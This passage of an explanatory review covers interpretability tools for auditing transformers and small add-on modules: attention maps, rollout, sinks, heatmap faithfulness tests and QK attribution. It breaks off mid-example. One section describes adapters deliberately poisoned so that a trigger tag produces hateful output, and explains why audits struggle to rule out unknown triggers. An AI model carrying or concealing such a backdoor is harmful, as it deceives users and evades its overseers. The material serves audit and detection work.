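# Visualisation tools for auditing attention and representations in neural networks

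## What is an auxiliary module, and what must an audit of one establish?

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside a neural network, called weights. Nobody writes down what any of them is for, so people who want to know how a trained network works have to find out afterwards. The field that attempts this is called interpretability. Much of its work uses visual displays, such as maps of where a language model's attention goes, plots of its intermediate values, and lists of the inputs to which some part of it responds most strongly. Drawing conclusions about a network from such a display is called visual inspection.

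An auditor has to establish both what a component does and that it does nothing else of importance. Often the component is a small add-on, with a few thousand to a few million parameters, attached to a language model with billions. Even for a component this small, the difficulty of the audit depends on what the auditor wants to claim and on how the add-on fits into the larger network, which today is nearly always a transformer.

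### One token through one layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After "Nobel Peace", a good model gives "Prize" most of the probability. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invented a mechanism for this phrase with one attention head and one neuron, which is enough to show how the parts fit together.

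The model first looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), *d* is 12,288. The vector at the position of "Peace" then passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of one layer, which are as follows, leaving out a rescaling of the vector before each step.

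Attention comes first. A layer has many attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at "Peace" by a learned matrix W_Q to get a shorter vector, the query. It multiplies the vectors at "Nobel" and "Peace" by another matrix, W_K, to get a key for each. The score for each position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If "Nobel" scores 2 and "Peace" scores 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

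To move information between positions, the head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix W_V to get a value, sums the values, weighted by attention, and multiplies the sum by W_O, which brings it back to *d* numbers. For position *i*, the head's output is the sum over earlier positions *j* (and *i* itself) of a_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O, where a_ij is the attention weight and x_j is the vector at *j*. The layer adds this output to the residual stream at "Peace". In Heimersheim and Nanda's small example, a head in the lowest layer copies "Nobel" across this way, so the position of "Peace" now carries both words.

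A head therefore consists of a QK circuit (W_Q and W_K), which determines where the head reads, and an OV circuit (W_V and W_O), which determines what it copies from there. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a paper on transformers built to be readable, points out that anyone can plot and read the attention pattern the QK circuit produces, while the vector the OV circuit copies is dense and need not correspond to anything a person could name.

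The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then multiplies the vector by a matrix W_in, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the outputs by W_out. Each output of the nonlinear function belongs to one neuron, which contributes a fixed vector scaled by that number. In the miniature, a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that MLP layers process information within a position and attention layers move it between positions.

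After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because each component only adds to the stream, the score of "Prize" is a sum with one term for each head and each MLP. Many of the displays researchers use depend on this sum.

### Words for what is inside

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes on a given input, such as the output of the "Prize" neuron on "Nobel Peace". Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next. A representation is the activations at one place in the network, treated as a vector that carries information about the input. For example, the residual stream at "Peace", after the head has done its copying, is a representation from which one could recover that "Nobel" came before. Ferrando and colleagues treat the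 two words as synonyms, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use "representation" only for the result of mapping the raw activations into a more readable set of coordinates. Their distinction is useful because it makes the analyst's choice of mapping explicit.

A direction is a line through the space of possible activation vectors. In the standard example, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen", so one direction seems to represent gender. A feature is a direction that researchers take to represent one recognisable property of the input, such as a left-facing curve in an image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give and work with three provisional ones.

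Many neurons and heads are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and consecutive line breaks. Elhage and colleagues propose superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions, and the networks stored more than two features once each feature was rare enough in the data.

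A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to undo this. Researchers train this second network to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, keeping both the rewriting error and the number of active features low. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an SAE in which one feature responds to "Hmm" and similar marks of hesitation. Joshi and colleagues stress that several different dictionaries can meet the training goal about equally well.

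Ablation means switching off a component to see how the output changes, for instance by setting the copying head's output to zero and checking whether the model still produces "Prize". The component's output can also be replaced with its average over a dataset. Activation patching, a related but more targeted method, overwrites a component's activations with ones saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with some activations from "The Louvre is in" and seeing how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

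### Four kinds of auxiliary module

An auxiliary module is a small trained part attached to a larger network, the host model. The commonest kind in practice is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to specialise a large model. Training leaves the host's weight matrix W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices, A and B. Where the host would compute W₀x from an input x, the adapted model computes

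W₀x + BAx,

usually with a constant scaling factor on the second term. If x has d_in entries and the output has d_out, then A has *r* rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and *r* columns, and *r*, the rank, is small. The adapter has r(d_in + d_out) parameters. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered host.

An auxiliary module can take up little disk space and still change its host model a great deal. Each attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or 151 million parameters, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices in all 96 layers, which takes about 18.9 million parameters at rank 4, roughly 0.01% of the model. At rank 1 it takes 4.7 million, and GPT-3 with an adapter of that size scored 73.4% on a test of writing database queries, compared with 73.8% after retraining all 175 billion parameters. Ward and colleagues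 also used a rank-1 adapter, on a host model of 32 billion parameters. Their adapter produces 448 numbers at each token, one for each matrix it modifies, and it recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from full retraining on three reasoning benchmarks.

In an adapter of rank greater than 1, the *r* numbers that A passes to B have no fixed meaning, because a change to B can undo any invertible mixing of them in A. An engineer can also add BA to W₀ before deployment and store only the sum. The auditor then has no separate module to inspect unless they also have the original host to subtract.

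A linear probe is even simpler. It is a linear classifier, ŷ = Wh + b, trained on a frozen host's activations h to predict some property, such as whether a film review is positive. On a host with 768 numbers per position, a probe with a single output has 769 parameters. A routing or gating network is part of the host's computation and determines which other parts run. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a small router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, so neurons specialised in German can stay idle on French text. The remaining kind is a network trained to model the host's attention by predicting or summarising where its heads will attend.

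These kinds differ in what they can do to the host. Adapters and routers change its computation on every token that passes through them. A probe only copies some activations, so it can cause harm only through what a person or program does with its output. An auditor mostly needs to know what a probe responds to, but with an adapter must also check the host's behaviour.

### Four claims an auditor might make

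Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, provide a concrete case. They trained adapters on ordinary instructions and answers but poisoned about one example in twenty: whenever the prompt carried a certain tag, the answer was a hateful sentence repeated ten times. Suppose an auditor receives such an adapter and singles out some part of it. There are four things the auditor might try to claim:

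- Response: the part becomes active when the tag is present.
- Cause: the part brings about the hateful answer.
- Sufficiency: the part produces the hateful answer by itself, with the rest of the adapter switched off.
- Nothing else: the adapter has no other effect of importance.

Recorded activations can support a response claim, which is a claim about correlation, but nothing stronger. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from the causal theorist Judea Pearl, with association on the lowest rung, then intervention, then counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, Bau Lab's teaching page *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* describes a probe that might recover the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the host probably doesn't use vowel counts. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers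 and found that roughly half are worded so that they can be read as claiming more than the method supports. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, and since a verb like "encodes" has both a weak and a strong sense, the true share of overclaiming may be much lower.

A causal claim needs an intervention, which can go in two directions. One can start from a run that shows the behaviour and corrupt a component to test whether it is necessary, or start from a run without the behaviour and restore the component to test whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If C fires only when A and B both do, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If C fires when either A or B does, restoring one is enough, but corrupting only one changes nothing. Real models contain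 the second arrangement. When researchers ablated heads that supply a name at the end of a sentence, backup heads took over, compensating for about 70% of the loss in one study. This made an important head look less important than it was.

What replaces the component also matters. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models (networks that score answers during training), warns that zeros can push a network into states it would not otherwise reach. Zeroing a whole adapter avoids this problem because it exactly restores the original host, which someone has trained and presumably tested. The risk remains when only part of an adapter is zeroed.

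A part can be sufficient for a behaviour and still depend on other parts. In the "Nobel Peace" miniature, restoring the output of the one neuron brings back "Prize" even though the copying head is also necessary, because the neuron's output already contains the result of the head's work. Similarly, a part of an adapter is sufficient only given the host it runs in. Masiak and colleagues set two explicit criteria. The hateful answer must appear on none of the test prompts when the candidate part is switched off, and its rate must stay within two standard errors of the intact model's when everything else in the adapter is switched off. Meeting both is good evidence about the behaviour they planted, but it does not show that the part is unique, and in some of their adapters several different sets of components appeared able to produce the behaviour.

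The nothing-else claim is the hardest of the four to establish because it covers inputs nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token prompts. If an auditor draws a million prompts at random from ordinary use and finds no problems, they can conclude with 95% confidence that problems occur on fewer than about three in a million such prompts. This bound does not cover other kinds of prompts, and whoever plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that does not appear in ordinary use. Interventions have the same limit. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results do not extend beyond the prompts used to produce them. Masiak and colleagues find their circuits by comparing prompts with the trigger to the same prompts without it, so the investigator must already know the trigger, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic.

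The Claude Haiku head that links years, words and line breaks shows how this goes wrong without any ill intent. Earlier researchers had studied only how it helps count the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found its other two functions by looking at its attention across a broad sample of text, but they still had not fully described what it does with years. When they ran one year after another through a fixed prompt, they noticed that its attention is strong only from 1000 to 1986.

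Elhage and colleagues propose listing every feature in the network to support claims of this kind. With a complete list, an auditor could say "no feature does this", which would cover even dangers nobody had thought to test for. Superposition makes the list hard to produce, because the features outnumber the neurons and nobody knows their directions in advance. Even a complete list would not be enough. A model that describes the world needs some representation of deceit, so the auditor would have to show that certain circuits don't use the deceit feature, which is harder than showing that the feature is absent.

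An adapter's small size limits what it can add to the host. The vector BAx is always a combination of the *r* columns of B, so a rank-1 adapter on one matrix can only add multiples of a single fixed vector to that matrix's output. This follows from the weights, so the auditor can establish it for every prompt without testing. But the adapter's size sets no comparable limit on how the added vector affects the host's later computation, and the results of Ward and colleagues suggest that even a very small adapter can change the host's behaviour a lot. The auditor also has to say in advance which effects count as important. An adapter typically shifts the output probabilities a little on nearly any input, so without a threshold, the claim that it does "nothing else" is false.

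### What the displays draw

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the field's shift from visualising heads to intervening on them. Interventions also produce pictures, so it helps to sort displays by what they show and ask which claim each could provide evidence about, assuming the viewer reads it correctly.

| What is drawn | Typical displays | Claims it could bear on |
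|---|---|---|
| Activations on one input | Attention map of a sentence; text shaded by how strongly a unit responds | Response, on that input |
| Activations over a dataset | Top-activating examples; scatter plots of many activation vectors | Response, across that dataset |
| Results of an intervention | Chart of how much the output changes when each component is off | Cause and sufficiency, on the prompts tested |
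| Weights | Heat map of a matrix; bars showing which features feed each neuron | Nothing else, in principle; response, as a hypothesis to test |

Ward and colleagues used several kinds of display to study a single adapter. For each of the adapter's directions, their dashboard shows the passages that activate it most strongly, beside one full text with the activations highlighted. On this evidence, one direction responds to the word "Wait". A separate chart shows how much the output shifts when they switch off each piece of the adapter. The effects are largest in a few middle and late layers, and the MLP pieces have more effect than the attention pieces. The dashboard did not establish what the directions cause. When the researchers tried to steer the model by adding the directions artificially, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see a noticeable effect, and they call the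 result inconclusive.

Any of these displays can refute a nothing-else claim, since one surprising example is enough. Only a display of the weights could establish one, because the module's weights and the host's weights together determine what happens on every input. Elhage and colleagues display the weights of their toy networks as a stacked bar for each neuron, with coloured blocks for the features that feed it, which makes polysemantic neurons easy to spot. They could draw these bars because they had invented the features themselves and knew what each column of the weight matrix stood for. The columns of an adapter's A matrix correspond instead to coordinates in the host's activations, which have no labels.

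## What does a map of attention weights show?

An attention map shows the attention weights of one head in a transformer. For a text of *n* tokens, the map is a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Row *i* shows how much weight the head gives each position when computing its output for position *i*. The weights in each row add up to 1, and brighter cells represent larger weights. In GPT-style models, nearly half of the grid is empty because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Google's BERT (2018), which was trained to fill in missing words, attends in both directions and uses the whole grid.

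An attention map displays the exact weights the model computed for a given input, so it is good evidence of where a head attended. However, a bright cell does not show that the corresponding word mattered for the output.

### Tools for drawing the maps

BertViz, an open-source tool that Vig (2019) presents in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, has three views. The head view shows the text twice, side by side, and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. The colour of a line identifies the attention head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. In one head of OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, every word attends to the word before it.

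Vig also used this view to look for gender bias. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", GPT-2 continued a sentence beginning with "She" as if the nurse were speaking, and one beginning with "He" as if the doctor were. In one head, "She" put a large weight on "nurse", while "He" put more on "doctor". Vig calls this a potential source of bias. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the map shows only how the head responded to two sentences. Finding out whether the head causes the difference in the continuations would require ablating it.

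The model view shows every head at once as a thumbnail, with one row per layer. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so a single text gives 384 maps. The words are too small to read at this size, but the shapes are still visible, and a cross-hatched thumbnail indicates a head that links two sentences.

The neuron view shows how the weights are computed. For a chosen token, it displays the query, the key at every other position, their elementwise product, their dot product, and the softmax result. Vig applied it to a head whose weights decrease with distance. The queries were nearly identical for every token after the first, and a few of their entries accounted for most of the decrease, which suggests that the head's weights depend little on what the words are. This is better evidence about the QK circuit than a map alone, and HeadVis and QK attribution take the approach further. None of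 Vig's three views shows the OV circuit, but Vig says a future version might display the value vectors.

*Dodrio* (2021) introduces a tool of the same name that handles the large number of maps by showing each head as a circle in a grid. Redder circles mark heads whose attention follows meaning, bluer circles mark heads whose attention follows grammar, and larger circles mark more important heads. These labels are broader than what the formulas behind them measure. For the grammar score, the tool checks how often the token a word attends to most is that word's grammatical parent. It does this separately for each type of grammatical relation and keeps the best result. For the meaning score, it compares the total attention each token receives with that token's sentiment score. Importance is, by default, the head's largest attention weight on a text, averaged over the dataset.

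By this measure, a head that always put 0.99 of its weight on a full stop would get a large circle. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, every head scored close to 1, so all the circles were the same size. The tool's developers had not yet run a user study when they published it. Their main example is a film review in which "it" refers to "film", and they found a head in which "it" attends strongly to "film". But the standard version of BERT has 144 heads, and someone who looks through that many expecting a certain pattern has a good chance of finding a head that fits.

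### The brightest cell can contribute least

Suppose a head gives three earlier positions the scores 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first position's cell is by far the brightest on a map.

The head multiplies each copied vector, x_j · W_V · W_O, by its attention weight and adds the sum to the residual stream. If the three copied vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1, their lengths after weighting are 0.07, 0.49 and 0.09. The first position has the brightest cell but contributes least, and the second contributes about seven times as much.

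*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing these weighted lengths instead of the weights. It calls this norm-based analysis, after the mathematical word for length. The calculation needs only quantities the model already computes.

A test of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages compared attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that heads copy from each position. BERT's input format places a separator token after each paragraph, and earlier researchers had noticed that many heads put very large weights on separators. The vectors copied from separators were short, especially where the weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For ordinary words it was only −0.06, so the lengths add variation that the map misses but don't systematically offset the weights.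 Vector length alone also reduces the influence of common words in BERT. Rarer words tend to have longer copied vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's rarity has almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model to test whether attention weights or vector lengths give a more accurate map, because people had already marked which German word corresponds to which English one. They took the brightest German word for each English word as its match and counted the errors. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two programs built for the task. The choice of which English word to assign to each row made a larger difference. The model produces a row when it has just taken in one English word and is about to produce the next, so the row could belong to either. Assigning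 it to the next word raised the error rate with weights from 29.8% to 47.7%.

Lengths can also mislead, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and later layers may not use a long vector. But lengths reflect the value vectors, which attention weights leave out, and this matters a good deal for auxiliary modules. For example, if an adapter changes only the value matrices, the attention maps in the first layer it modifies are the same with and without it. Every head there still reads from the same places but copies something different. The maps can change only in later layers, as an indirect effect.

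### Attention sinks

Softmax can explain the large weights on separators. It makes each row add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no position matches the query well. Training can direct that weight to a position whose copied vector is close to zero. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT uses separators this way, partly because changing the weights on them hardly affected its predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this explanation.

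In GPT-style models the weight usually goes to the first token, which is the only one that every later position can read. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. The first token often appears whatever the text is about, so a reader can learn almost nothing about that word from a bright first column.

If a sink at the first token takes 0.95 of a row, the remaining 0.05 is nearly invisible on an ordinary colour scale, though it may account for most of what the head copies. Averaging many heads, a common way to reduce the number of maps, produces a map that mostly shows the sink. Some people delete the first column and rescale the rest, but this can make a nearly idle head look active. A head with 0.98 on the first token and 0.015 on another word then appears to put 0.75 on that word. Drawing weighted lengths avoids both problems, provided that the vector copied from the sink is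 short.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero and colleagues argued that sinks are useful to the model because they prevent over-mixing. Each layer blends information from different positions, and without sinks the vectors in a deep model reading a long text would become too alike. If this is right, sinks should be stronger in models trained on longer texts, and their experiments supported this prediction. This explanation goes further than the softmax one but is compatible with it, since a head that limits mixing must still put its weight somewhere harmless.

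The remedies change the architecture so that a head can switch itself off. Qiu and colleagues, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, also from 2025, multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which largely removes the sink. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released the same year, add a learned term to the total by which softmax divides. In the example above, an extra score of 3 would add 20.1 to the total and reduce the three weights to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which add up to only 0.36. The rows of a gpt-oss map therefore no longer add up to 1, and a dim row can mean that the head is barely active. With a gate, the rows still add up to 1 and the map doesn't show whether the gate is open.

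### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention maps predates this work on transformers and concerned simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions while updating a running memory. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of the vectors at all the words and passes it to a classifier. This should be a favourable case for attention maps, because there is only one map and it comes just before the output.

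"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, and with the effect of deleting each word. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For gradients, the average was between 0.35 and 0.47 on most of the classification tasks, but only about 0.1 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the average rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. They attribute the difference to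 the LSTM's vector at each word already containing information from neighbouring words, so the weight on that position does not apply to that word alone.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights could produce the same prediction when the rest of the model was kept fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model's original weights were highest on the word "waste", but a set that was highest on "was" gave the same prediction. Hospital records were an exception. When the model had predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the record are decisive.

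In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied an easier test to attention, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. The researchers set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

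Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which supports using attention weights as a guide to importance. In the great majority of cases, though, removing the top-weighted item did not change the decision. In a second test, items were removed one after another until the decision changed, starting with either the largest weight or the largest gradient. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found.

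*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace, accepted their correlation results but objected to their experiment with alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights from the text. Jain and Wallace bypassed this part and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any one model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one.

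"Attention is not not Explanation" added controls that the earlier "Attention is not Explanation" lacked. One was to train the same model with its attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news tasks this barely changed the score (0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect), so the attention map on those tasks could not have explained much. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another control was to use the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights therefore carry information about which words are useful, even to a different model.

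Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that attention weights can mislead, because a model can be trained to make nearly the same predictions as another with a quite different attention map. They conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. An auditor needs a faithful explanation, and by that standard the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Neither supports inferring the cause of an output from an attention map.

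None of these experiments used a transformer, and Serrano and Smith name multi-head attention and self-attention as cases that might behave differently. In one respect the problem is worse in a transformer, because many different sets of weights can give the same output. In standard BERT, a head's output for each token depends on the weighted sum of value vectors with 64 entries each. A text of 500 tokens gives 500 weights, which must satisfy 64 equations to keep that sum unchanged and one more to add up to 1. This leaves at least 435 independent ways to change the weights without changing the head's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, since the QK circuit might never produce most of these alternatives, but the map includes differences that cannot affect the rest of the network.

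The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that different sets of attention weights can produce the same model output. Similarly, the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes raw attention maps as unreliable causal explanations.

### Following attention through many layers

In a transformer's upper layers, the vector at each position is a mixture of information from many tokens. A bright cell in layer 10 shows that a head attended to a position, but much of the information there may have come from other positions. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed a correction called attention rollout.

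Rollout first averages the maps of all the heads in a layer into one matrix W. Because the residual stream carries each position's vector forward unchanged and the layer only adds to it, the method then averages W with the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Finally, it multiplies the matrices of successive layers, A_L · … · A₂ · A₁. Each entry of the product sums all the possible routes from a token to a position in the top layer, with each route counted as the product of the weights along it.

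In a GPT-style model given two tokens, the first token can attend only to itself. If the second puts 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on itself in every layer, averaging with the identity changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Rollout then attributes 0.7 of the second position to its own token after one layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.7¹², or about 0.01, after twelve. The other 99% goes to the first token, although each layer's attention map gives it only 0.6. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models that attend in both directions, and warn that rollout in GPT-style models will favour the earliest tokens unless one corrects for how many positions each token can attend to. An attention sink on the first token makes this bias worse.

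They tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the effect on the prediction. In the top layer, this effect had a correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. Their other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass through the network. Its correlation was 0.70. On a publicly available DistilBERT model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the methods with gradients instead. The correlations were all low, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout may therefore work well on a small model with a clear-cut grammatical task and fail on an ordinary pretrained one.

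Rollout's assumptions make that unsurprising. It treats an attention weight as the share of information that moves, which ignores the lengths of the copied vectors. It gives attention and the residual stream equal shares in every layer, whatever their actual sizes, and counts every head equally. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which can amplify or erase information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which still uses the method, defines "influence" as influence within the rollout calculation, not the actual evolution of the model's hidden vectors.

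Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer is being explained. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by altering attention and observing how the output changes, adapted rollout to GPT-style models for comparison. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision in picking out the relevant text was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches, which may come from the same one-directional reading. The gap in precision is large, although the comparison somewhat favours the paper's own method because rollout was not designed for GPT-style models.

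Gradient-weighted variants try to make the map specific to one answer. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of that answer's score with respect to the weight, usually discard the negative results, and then combine heads and layers much as rollout does. A head's output is a sum of copied vectors multiplied by their weights, so the gradient for one weight measures how much the vector copied from that position raises or lowers the answer's score. This accounts for the vector's length and direction, which the plain map leaves out. The method assumes that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of a large one. That assumption fails when several parts of the model can substitute for one another, as backup heads do, or when the model is already so certain that small changes barely affect its output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a related method, relevance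 propagation, which passes the answer's score backwards through both the attention and the MLP layers and keeps the total constant at each step.

### Testing heatmaps against random ones

A heatmap that looks sensible can still misrepresent the model, and the direct way to check is to remove what it highlights from the input. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, did this for image classifiers that sort semiconductor wafers by defect pattern. They used rollout to explain the decisions of one of the models, ViT-Tiny, a transformer that treats small patches of the image as tokens.

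The maps for the other three models come from Grad-CAM, a gradient method for networks whose layers produce grids of activations, each grid responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the chosen class's score over each grid, weights the grid by that average, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. Two of these models, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third, Swin-Tiny, is a transformer that keeps its activations in a grid.

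The test sets pixels to zero, from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap, and records the model's probability for its original answer. If the model relies on the brightest pixels, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. The table gives this area for one trained copy of each model. The random control removes pixels in random order. RISE uses nothing from inside the model. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the probability high.

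| Model and heatmap | Heatmap order | Random order | RISE order | Heatmap order, pixels blurred instead of zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout did far better than chance. Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks did no better than a random order, although its smooth patches of colour look like reasonable explanations. On ResNet18, the coloured patch appeared in nearly the same corner for every type of defect. A viewer could easily miss this, because the usual display lays the heatmap over the wafer, whose own pattern shows through.

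The difference comes more from the method than from the model. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, it scored 0.492, again about the same as chance. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so combining layers helped. ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four classifiers, but the ranking was the same on images that all four classified correctly.

RISE beat every other method in this test, including rollout. It has an advantage because, like the test, it works by setting pixels to zero, but its scores still show that all four models rely on pixels a heatmap could have highlighted.

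The last column of the table shows that the test's results depend on how pixels are removed. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead of zeroing them, rollout lost its lead and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM scored best. Blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it for the model to recognise, which would lower the score of a precise heatmap. Zeroing, on the other hand, can produce wafers unlike any the model saw in training. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of model, heatmap method and way of removing pixels, and that anyone reporting a score should name all three.

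A repeat of the study used photographs of manufactured objects such as carpets and transistors, with one trained copy of each model. Rollout had the worst deletion score of the four (0.770, against 0.413 for ResNet18 with Grad-CAM), yet its heatmaps overlapped most with the defects that people had marked by hand. An engineer who saw a heatmap highlight a scratch would conclude that the model was using the scratch, but in the deletion test the model's answer depended much less on the highlighted pixels than the heatmap implies.

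## Can an attention head be understood from its queries, keys and outputs?

An attention map shows which positions a head attended to, but not why it attended to them or what it copied from them. Newer tools break a head's scores and outputs into features that a person can name, which makes some heads quite easy to understand. For other heads, even the tools' developers have only a partial description.

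### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A query and a key are each a residual vector multiplied by a matrix, so the score that a head gives position *j* when it computes its output for position *i* is

s_ij = x_i · M · x_jᵀ, with M = W_Q · W_Kᵀ / √k,

where *k* is the number of entries in a key and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. This formula is bilinear: if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores of those parts.

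In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues used this property in a method called QK attribution. They trained SAEs that write each residual vector as a sum of features, x_i = Σ_m f_m(i) · v_m + e_i. Here v_m is the direction of feature *m*, f_m(i) is its activation at position *i*, and e_i is the error that the SAE leaves over. Multiplying out gives

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(i) · f_n(j) · (v_m · M · v_nᵀ) + terms that contain an error or a constant bias.

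Each term in the double sum corresponds to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The factor in brackets depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions, so it is the same for every text.

One prompt that Kamath and colleagues studied mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". The table gives invented numbers for a head that attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue". Activations are in brackets, and each cell is the product of the two activations and the factor for that pair.

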